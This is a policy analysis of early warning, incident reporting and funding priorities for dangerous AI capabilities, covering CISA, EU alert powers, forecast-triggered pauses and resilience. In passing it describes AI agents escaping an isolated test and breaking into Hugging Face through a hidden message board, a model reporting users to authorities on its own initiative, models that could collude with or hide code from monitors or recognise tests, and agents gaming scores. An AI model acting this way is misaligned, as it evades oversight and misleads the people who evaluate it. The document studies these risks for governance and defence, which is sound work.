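4. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and tells the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and limits how people can use it.
5. The agencies responsible for each part of the country's infrastructure work with the developer, using the model to find flaws so that operators can repair them.
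6. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar abilities and attacks, with little effect.

The story ends well because the company reports promptly, CISA can test the model itself, the model is as useful for repairing systems as for attacking them, and the hostile state needs a year to catch up. Even then, defenders have time to work only while attackers either don't know that the ability exists or can't get a model that has it.

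Hacking is an unusually favourable example because defenders can use the same ability. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that early warning "helps little if there can be no response to it". It suggests that Congress could require developers to give models with advanced hacking skills to infrastructure defenders before anyone else. Congress could also give the government a time-limited power to halt the development or release of a dangerous system. This power matters most for dangers that nobody can fix quickly.

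O'Brien and colleagues found that no American agency was clearly responsible for dealing with a model that deceives its operators or copies itself elsewhere. They would leave such cases with the coordinator until it found a more suitable owner, so the office meant to pass on warnings would also have to organise the response.

### Why finders might stay silent, or report too much

Companies worry that the government will leak their secrets or use a report against them. Independent testers face legal risks. A tester who prompts a model to work out classified nuclear information could break the law by receiving it, and the only way to confirm that a model can design an illegal drug may be to make the drug. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted the coordinator to arrange legal protection for people who report.

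The opposite problem is too many reports. If the definition of a dangerous ability is vague, companies may report everything to avoid blame for leaving something out. O'Brien and colleagues cite the difficulties of the American hotline for child sexual abuse material as an example.

By one estimate, the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each report would cost $80,000 if there were 100 and $8,000 if there were 1,000. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, with less than four working days for each. That might be enough time to decide where a report should go, but hardly enough to check a difficult biological finding. To save time, the office could use a standard form and give priority to reports from evaluators it already trusts.

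In their proposal to Congress, Kraprayoon and colleagues placed this office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving test results from AI companies under an executive order signed by President Biden. They compared the small initial office to a "fire alarm" that would respond to large, sudden jumps in AI ability, and expected Congress to expand it once evidence of danger was firmer. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president.

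Congress soon had that evidence, since OpenAI rated a model Critical for cyber ability in September 2026. By then the reporting system had weakened. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Mehta (2026) writes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither the bureau nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, can require companies to report incidents.

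### Deciding on a response before the warning arrives

Newer proposals are meant to fix particular weaknesses in this design. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) focus on what happens if companies stop cooperating voluntarily.

A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them can seem more dangerous than rivals that disclose less. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 after disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Testers then found that several other companies' models sometimes did the same. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that lawyers had advised one developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might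 expose it to liability or regulation.

Under one set of proposals, Congress would protect whistleblowers, and officials would prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. Agencies and companies would jointly rehearse their response to an incident and review what went wrong after a real one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get $59.2 million a year, up from between $10 million and $20 million in 2025.

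However, it may be hard to tell when voluntary sharing has failed, because a company that hides a worrying result also hides the evidence of that failure. Whistleblowers can help, but only if they recognise the danger and know that their employer has not reported it. A government that waits for proof that voluntary sharing has failed before making reports compulsory may not act until after a serious incident.

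In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks early and respond to emergencies.

#### Forecasts that trigger a pause

Most commitments to act depend on a test showing that a model already has a dangerous ability. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes an earlier trigger. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would continually estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months, assuming the developer carried on with its plans. If the probability rose too high, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for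 a fixed period.

Each forecast would need precise terms. In one of Abaluck's examples, the forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, and estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029. The incident would count only if the model was a substantial cause.

Such forecasts are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely if the first were right and 99% likely if the second were, so that outcome would be only weak evidence for the second. And if a forecast triggers a pause, the release it describes never happens, so nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

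Abaluck would test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates, security incidents and scores on biology tests. This is sensible, but skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to predicting pandemics. He finds that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as people with a proven record. He would have such people forecast too until the models catch up.

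The pause rule could also produce many false alarms. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of several separate risks. If ten forecasts each had a 2% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given month, and their errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm that month would be 18%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. Abaluck leaves the right threshold for further work, but says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly demand immediate action.

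Companies would have a strong reason to hide information from the forecasters, so Abaluck proposes audits and penalties that could include criminal charges. The AI models being watched might also hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Using different forecasting models, and not telling the developer which ones, makes both harder. For now, the forecasts look most useful as extra advice to regulators, because an automatic pause would require much better evidence that they are accurate.

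#### Lessons from bank regulation

Mehta addresses two further problems. A company may report a danger when no one has agreed what to do about it, and a weakness found at one company may exist at several others. He adapts rules that regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, which make banks hold more capital when their assets are riskier.

The first layer of his scheme is a clearinghouse like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but for models that companies use internally. Working groups would agree in advance on immediate steps, such as disconnecting a model from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies. For example, if the same trick defeated the safeguards of two developers, the coordinator could warn the others before their own reviews found the problem.

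In the second layer, a model that could do more damage would need stronger controls. Mehta measures the potential damage as:

**effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose two models have the same training compute and an autonomy of 0.8, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other, kept in an isolated environment, 0.05. The isolated model gets a tenth of the other's score. Mehta sets a minimum for reach in very capable models, because a model's reach can grow quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test, which shows why the minimum is wise.

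A separate figure is the total hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted toward independent testers and those with better access. For example, 1,000 hours would count in full if testers had full access to the model's internals, but as 200 if they had access only to its answers. A third figure measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to tighter isolation, slower release or more audits, and a bad result on a dangerous-capability test could tighten the controls immediately.

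Mehta admits that the weights are only illustrative and that companies would try to game the scores, as banks did. His scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and does not deal with companies that refuse to follow the rules. Precise-looking numbers could also give false assurance. A central bank can lend money to a bank whose safety buffer fails, but there is no equivalent rescue once a dangerous AI system has spread.

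The coordinator could become a danger, because a government might use safety reports to punish companies it dislikes or to force them to help its intelligence services. Mehta would limit by law what officials could do with the information, keep model weights and users' data out of the reports, and require the legislature to renew the system periodically. The shared reporting and agreed emergency steps seem closer to usable than the formulas, since neither depends on accurate scores.

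### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives a company two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but Meta has not.

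California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Some computer security rules are stricter. O'Brien and colleagues note that American federal agencies must report their own cyber incidents within an hour of discovering them.

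A deadline shortens the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, but it can't make a company discover it sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. A 72-hour limit starting that day would have let the company wait until 23 July to report it. These reporting duties also help little in the imagined hacking case, where evaluators find a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it.

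### Europe's alert power

The EU also has an official body that can raise an alarm without waiting for an incident. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, whose main tasks include alerting its AI Office to large-scale risks. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, is a member of the panel.

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, as Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* sets out, so an alert needs 31 votes. This threshold prevents a few worried experts from sending the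 Commission an alert, but it would also block an alert that 30 members supported.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. That wording does not require it to investigate or restrict the model.

On 9 October 2026, 80 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The Commission's description of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions this meeting but no alert. The panel has apparently not publicly used its power to issue alerts, even in a year with several incidents of the kind it exists to consider.

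The Commission can act without an alert, and it moved faster than the panel. Its powers to investigate and fine developers began on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first legally binding requests for information, some about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

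Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* cites officials who said that both companies had told the Commission about those incidents before telling the public. An association of small technology companies nevertheless complained to Soares's publication that Europe's response had been "silence". Officials may have been acting privately, but other companies couldn't learn from a response that wasn't public.

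Lawyers and politicians also disagree about whether the rules apply early enough. Four members of the European Parliament argue that they don't cover research, testing or development, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. A Commission spokesman replied that the rules apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. His reading would cover an escaped agent that attacks a European company. It would less clearly cover a dangerous ability found in a contained test, which is when a warning would be most useful.

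Even a regulator with clear powers may find it hard to check a warning. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States imposed export controls. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such a body would also find it hard to check warnings unless the countries where developers are based agreed to give it access.

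### What public incident records can show

Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so outsiders rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both draw heavily on news coverage and are good at showing what kinds of harm have occurred. For example, a hospital planning to use an AI agent can look up how similar agents have failed elsewhere.

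Counts of recorded incidents are a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. If the number of recorded incidents doubled in a year while the use of AI tripled, the rate of incidents would have fallen by a third. The count could also double simply because journalists had become more interested. Incidents that embarrass a company but harm nobody outside it may never reach the news.

Database entries often omit causes too. An entry based on Hugging Face's 16 July announcement of a security incident could have recorded an intrusion, but not the message board that OpenAI's agents had been using since May, which could be found only in the company's records. If the database had relied on the first news reports alone, its readers would have seen a need for better network defences but not the need to watch how agents communicate.

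Confidential reporting could fill some of these gaps if regulators asked about causes and near misses and published the general lessons without revealing company secrets. Egan and colleagues' proposal for a review after each incident would serve this purpose. A regulator that only counted reports would learn little more than it could from the public databases.

### How many months a warning buys

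A developer that withholds a dangerous model can't stop others from building one. Egan and colleagues observe that once the leading models have an ability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models reliably gain it soon after. Recent estimates put open-weight models about four months behind the leading models overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. After that, criminals may have a similar model that nobody can withdraw.

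The time a defender needs depends on the danger. Suppose a warning concerns a model's hacking ability. Officials might take 14 days to confirm the finding and another 30 to agree on a response. Experts might then spend 30 days using the model to find the most important flaws, and operators might take 90 days to install the repairs, so the whole process would take 164 days.

| Time until attackers have a similar model | Days available | Margin |
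|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 122 | −42 days |
| 7 months | About 213 | +49 days |
| 1 year, as in the imagined case above | 365 | +201 days |

The same response is therefore comfortable in O'Brien and colleagues' story but six weeks late if an open-weight model catches up in four months.

Defenders can recover some of that time. OpenAI announced 27 days before launching GPT-6 Astra that the model might have reached the company's Critical level. If the four months run from a model's release, an equally early warning would cut the shortfall from 42 days to 15. Starting the search for flaws while officials were still confirming the result could save another 14 days. Operators could also start with the systems where an attack would do the most harm, so that those were repaired in time even if the full response finished a little late.

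Restricting access to a model can help in the same way. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, partly to give cybersecurity defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Those partners could look for flaws in their own systems before criminals had a similar tool. But rivals kept working, so the head start would last only until another developer released a similar model widely.

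Estimates of the gap are also averages, so a particular ability could spread faster or slower. If someone stole the original model, there would be no gap. But an open-weight model that matches a leading model's test scores may still be worse at attacking a real network, which would give defenders more time than the scores suggest.

Four months is enough to restrict a model, warn the operators of important systems and fix the worst flaws. It is rarely enough to pass a law, and it may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. For dangers that require a new law or vaccine, governments need to have the legal powers and factories ready before the warning, or they need forecasts that arrive much earlier than test results.

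### Would people stop listening?

Frequent false alarms could eventually make people ignore warnings, and the officials who receive them may be sceptical from the start. Uuk's newsletter reports that President Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax", and an administration that shares his view would start ignoring warnings after fewer false alarms.

Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on what people have to do about it. Suppose only one warning in 20 is genuine, and each one delays a product for two weeks at a cost of $50 million. The 20 delays cost $1 billion. If the genuine warning has a 50% chance of preventing $10 billion in damage, it saves $5 billion on average, so responding to all 20 is worthwhile. But if each warning stopped a company's development for six months and cost $1 billion, responding to all 20 would cost $20 billion to save the same $5 billion. That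 might still be justified if the danger were a pandemic instead of a $10 billion loss.

False alarms can also erode trust, because the people who bear their cost see 19 delays that seem to have achieved nothing. Explaining afterwards why each alarm went off, and what would have happened if it had been real, may help keep that trust. Rehearsals may help as well, because staff who have practised a response already know what to do when a real warning comes.

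Commercial interests can distort warnings in either direction. A developer may play down a danger to protect a launch, or exaggerate it to advertise how powerful its model is. Restricting a model to chosen customers can be a sincere precaution, but companies have also had ordinary business reasons to reserve their best models for paying or strategically important clients. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which motive is behind it.

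This is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer check the finding. In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, CISA would test the model before raising the alarm further, and in Europe the AI Office has the legal power to run its own evaluation. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos gave governments evidence about its hacking skills that was independent of Anthropic. But a check takes time, and a government that waited for the result before acting could lose weeks of a four-month warning.

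A better arrangement would require less evidence for less burdensome responses. CSET argues that companies can report safety tests with little extra effort, since they are probably running them already, so a modest suspicion is enough reason to tell the government privately. Asking a few infrastructure operators to check their systems requires somewhat more evidence. Halting a company's development requires much more, unless the danger is so great and imminent that waiting for confirmation would be riskier.

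## Should early warning be funded before other safety research?

A funder with about $10 million and two years has good reason to start with early warning. The case is weaker for a government or foundation that can spend far more, because experts rated several more expensive kinds of research about as important. It is also weaker for dangers that people can already detect but are not prepared to act on.

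### The case for starting with warning

A good warning makes other spending more effective. Suppose a government has $100 million for defences, enough to protect against either AI-designed pathogens or AI-assisted cyberattacks but not both, and doesn't know which will come first. The right choice would prevent $1 billion in damage and the wrong one would prevent none, so a guess would prevent $500 million on average. If tests and forecasts let officials choose correctly 80% of the time, the average would rise to $800 million, making the information worth $300 million. It would be worth much less if the government could afford both defences or had already committed the money.

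Early warning research may also produce quick results for modest sums. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders with less than $10 million and up to two years to support independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and test environments for groups of agents. They recommend AI-specific security engineering to funders with more than $10 million and two to five years. They based this advice on survey respondents' ratings, not on the costs of actual projects. Part of it also doesn't match the survey's ranking. The recommended oversight tools are for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, but the survey's scalable oversight areas ranked between 32nd and 69th.

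Warnings may also persuade governments that are waiting for evidence. CSET noted in 2024 that some experts compared the risks of advanced AI to pandemics and nuclear war, while others doubted that near-future systems would be capable enough to pose such risks. It recommended that the government hedge by requiring companies to report their safety tests. A politician who doubts the danger might accept this cheap requirement but reject an expensive security programme. CSET was defending reporting rules rather than research grants, but how useful those rules are depends on how good the tests are.

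### Important work that needs a larger budget

If the survey had ranked areas by importance alone, research on how language models reason would have tied with forecasting for first place, and controlling access to models would have tied with deception evaluations for third. Reasoning research and access control ranked lower because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in either area.

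The table shows six areas with large gaps between importance and tractability. The last column gives the tractability score each area would have needed to match agent monitoring's promise score of 19.70.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap | Rank on promise | Tractability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 44th | 4.15 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 | 41st | 4.31 |
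| How language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 12th | 3.94 |
| Weight security | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 31st | 4.38 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 | 23rd | 4.31 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 39th | 4.64 |

Supply-chain security protects the hardware, software and data that go into an AI system. Weight security keeps thieves from copying a model's parameters (its weights), and confidential computing protects a model and its data while they are in use. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge try to extract information that a model has learned, even when its ordinary answers would not reveal it.

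Research on reasoning would have finished fourth overall, ahead of agent monitoring, if two of the four people who rated its tractability had each scored it one point higher. With only three or four raters per question, the survey can't show that this research is a worse investment than most early warning work.

The security areas would need a much larger change, but a bigger budget might produce it. If $100 million over five years raised the tractability of every area in the table to 4.25, while scores for early warning stayed the same, research on reasoning would tie for first place, access control would tie for fourth, and supply-chain security would come just after agent monitoring. Early warning would probably benefit from the extra money too. But if every area reached the maximum tractability score of 5, the ranking would depend only on importance, and early warning would share the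 top places with these rivals.

Security also makes warnings more useful. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can restrict its own model, but not a copy that someone has already stolen. This is a strong reason for a government with a large budget to pay for both testing and security. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments take on the expensive security work because others may be unable to fund it for long enough.

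### Work that divides the experts

Respondents agreed much more about the importance of research on detecting danger than about research on building safe systems. The five areas with the strongest agreement in the survey all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. The most disputed area, with a variance of 2.80, was building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified. The published figures imply that seven or eight of its 12 raters strongly agreed that it was important, while three or four disagreed or strongly disagreed.

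Circuit analysis, the search for the parts of a model's network that produce a particular behaviour, came next, with a variance of 2.56. It averaged 3.43 for importance and 3.17 for tractability, and finished 60th.

A low average rating is a poor reason to reject disputed research if the optimists expect a very large benefit. Suppose that funding better monitors would certainly prevent 5% of future harm, while funding verifiable systems has a one-in-five chance of preventing half of it. The second option will probably fail, but on average it prevents 10% of the harm, twice as much as monitoring. A foundation that supports dozens of projects can accept that some will fail. It should still ask the sceptics for their reasons, because they may think the chance of success is one in a thousand.

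Learning theory, which tries to explain mathematically why deep neural networks learn as well as they do, ranked lowest. Its four areas came 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. More money would not have brought it near the top, because raters gave it low scores for importance. Even with a perfect 5 for tractability, the best-placed of the four areas would have risen only to 43rd. Each area had only three raters, so the rankings are weak evidence that learning theory has little value, but they give a funder no reason to put it ahead of early warning.

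### Detection without action

Detecting a danger cures nothing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nine of their 15 most promising areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring instead of solutions to root causes. A simple model shows how much this matters:

**harm averted ∝ chance of detection × chance of action**

The chance of action is the probability that people respond well enough to prevent the harm once somebody detects a danger. The following numbers are invented.

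| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Better detection | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Better action | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Doubling the chance of action doubles the harm averted, while the better detector increases it by less than a fifth. A perfect detector would raise the product of the chances of detection and action to only 0.30, and raising the chance of action from 0.30 to 0.375 would have the same effect.

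The advice reverses when detection is less likely to succeed than action. If the chances were 0.20 for detection and 0.60 for action, their product would be 0.12. Making action certain to succeed would raise it only to 0.20, while raising the chance of detection to 0.50 would bring it to 0.30.

In 2026, one AI company failed to respond adequately to warning signs, and another failed to detect a problem before release. OpenAI had three signs of trouble before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a more sensitive detector might have changed little. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents that pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Better detection would have been valuable there, because nobody could respond to behaviour that the audits had missed. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including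 a hacking challenge that a model can't solve within the rules.

The model doesn't include the cost of each improvement. A research grant might well raise the chance of detection by 15 points, but it can't make a company delay a profitable launch. A funder that pays only for technical research may therefore be right to choose detection even where detection is already stronger than action. This argument is weaker for a funder that also pays for emergency planning or legal work.

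The model also treats detection and action as independent, but a clearer warning is easier to act on. If the better detector increased the chance of action from 0.30 to 0.40, the product would be 0.38 instead of 0.285. False alarms can make action less likely. If the new detector produced so many that the chance of action fell to 0.25, the product would be 0.2375, slightly lower than before the improvement.

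The model also leaves out timing, so a detection one minute before a disaster counts the same as one a year before. It leaves out anything that prevents or reduces harm without a warning, such as a safer AI system or a hospital that can work offline.

### Would extra money change anything?

AI companies already test and monitor their own models, so a donor could pay for work that would have happened anyway. O'Brien and colleagues list companies, non-profit organisations and government institutes that were already doing such research in 2025. They claim it was still underfunded, and give some examples of grants, but they don't base this claim on a comparison of spending across research areas.

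The grants suggest that testing was not neglected. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given $25 million to projects that test AI agents on realistic tasks, two and a half times the $10 million respondents considered when they rated tractability. It also planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research. Two of those areas covered models that hide dangerous behaviour or only pretend to share their developers' aims, and an even split would have given the two about $3.8 million in total.

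These figures come from one funder and predate the incidents of 2026. They don't show how many people worked on testing compared with security or research on reasoning, or how much companies spent on each. Current totals for money and staff in each area would help a funder more than another ranking of importance, because they would show where an extra $10 million would make a large difference.

Independent testing is the best answer to the objection about companies' spending. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that companies underinvest in looking for hidden abilities, since a low test result can suit a company, though they note that Anthropic has done some of this work. A grant to outside testers can pay for research a company has little reason to do well, but a grant for tools a company needs to protect its own business may only save the company money.

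Outside researchers also need access to models, which money alone may not buy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments encourage companies to waive fees for poorly funded researchers and to let outside researchers use models before release. If a company refuses, a donor might achieve more by funding research on open-weight models or supporting efforts to gain access.

### When tests take the place of decisions

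Measurement can also replace action. A company can publish a long list of test results and treat them as proof that it has behaved responsibly. Officials can commission another study each time the last one is inconclusive, while developers keep releasing new models.

The greater danger is that reassuring results lead people to release a model they should have held back. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) explain how this could happen even if every experiment is sound. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test. Someone then has to judge from all those results how the model will behave in the world. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors are likely if the results share assumptions or methods.

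For example, suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising them as tests, the chance is still 10%, and a developer that assumed independence would understate the risk a hundredfold.

Tests can share a weakness, which is a good reason to be careful about which ones to fund. A fourth test with the same weakness as the first three adds almost nothing, while one built on different evidence, such as records of ordinary use, could add a lot. The overlap is a weak reason to stop testing, however, because a developer with no results would still have to decide whether to release the model, with less information.

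Funders can also make it harder to use tests as an excuse for delay. Before paying for a study, they can ask which decision it would inform, who would make that decision and what result would change it. If nobody can answer, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

### Resilience works without a warning

Some measures limit harm even when every detector fails. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough because AI accidents will be a normal part of life. He borrows this idea from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technologies such as industrial plants and aircraft. When such a system has many closely connected parts, several small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

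Many of Jackson's proposals are simple. A business can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake leaves it with a few unwanted parts instead of thousands. An electricity company can keep the equipment and skills to run its network without AI. Data centre operators can learn to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's.

Most resilience measures work whether a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent acting alone caused the harm. Many are also useful if the AI danger never comes. For instance, a hospital system that prepares for an engineered pandemic will cope better with a natural one, whereas a test for whether a model can help design a pathogen has no use outside AI. This is the best argument for funding resilience before early warning.

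The earlier model can include resilience:

**remaining harm = (1 − chance of detection × chance of action) × (1 − share of harm that resilience prevents)**

At the starting chances of 0.80 and 0.30, warnings leave 76% of the harm. If resilience prevented a fifth of that, about 61% would remain, a reduction of 15 percentage points, compared with only 4.5 points from the better detector. But resilience helps less when warnings work well. With chances of 0.95 and 0.60, warnings leave 43% of the harm, and the same resilience would remove about nine points. The calculation leaves out cost, and preparing every hospital and power company in a country would cost far more than developing a better monitor.

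Jackson does not estimate what his proposals would cost or how much harm they would prevent. He illustrates the benefits with an imaginary country whose costs from AI accidents are 5% lower than its rival's, so his paper better supports the general case for resilience than any particular budget. He also deliberately sets aside the most extreme dangers. Backup systems help a lot after a power cut but protect much less against an AI system that people can no longer control.

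Resilience doesn't remove the need for warning either. Jackson himself wants emergency managers to set up warning processes and build relationships with companies that use AI, so that they hear about trouble sooner. A firm that plans to disconnect from a network during an AI incident needs to know that the incident has started. Much of the money for resilience would come from businesses and public services, not research budgets, so a foundation that funds research may not face a direct choice between warning and resilience.

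### Has AI made cures cheaper?

The survey's tractability scores rested on the assumption that people would do most of the research. By 2026, AI agents could do some of it. That spring, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, seeking power, revealing private information, and agreeing with users who are wrong.

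For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

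The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each test:

**gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)**

Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. A method therefore had to improve behaviour on every test to score well. If it closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

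The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. With these methods, models usually did better than the originals in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

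An agent still cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, compared with $150 an hour. At those rates, the survey's $10 million would buy about 67,000 hours of human work or 2.5 million hours of agent work. An agent's hour may be worth less, but $10 million probably buys much more research on this kind of problem than respondents assumed in early 2025.

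Rating such problems as more tractable would not by itself put them ahead of early warning. Defending models against jailbreaks and hidden malicious instructions, two of the problems in the study, ranked 51st in the survey. If its tractability score rose from 3.25 to 4.25, it would tie for 21st.

The study is also less informative about the areas that came closest to early warning. Its agents needed a reliable score to improve, and nobody has an equally good score for whether people understand how a model reasons. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is most dangerous on questions like this, where people can't easily recognise a wrong answer. An AI researcher trained to win human approval would mainly make mistakes that its reviewers tend to miss.

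Even with clear scores, Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating. But they used Claude Opus 4.8 to check agents built on the same model, so the checker may have missed some of the same things the agents did. The study also came from Anthropic's own fellows programme and staff, so outside researchers would need to repeat it before funders relied heavily on the result.

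If the result holds, it strengthens the case for early warning of new or rare failures, because agents can only correct a failure that somebody has already discovered and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues write that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or rare, and they suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have. In the earlier model, easier fixes raise the chance that people act on a warning, so each improvement in detection prevents more harm. If that chance rises from 0.30 to 0.60, an extra ten percentage points of detection prevents twice as much harm.

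AI agents may be less help with finding unfamiliar failures than with training them away. When METR asked models to design new evaluations in 2026, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Until that changes, people who can find such failures and turn them into good tests will be scarcer than agents that can train the failures away, and a funder should expect to pay for those people.
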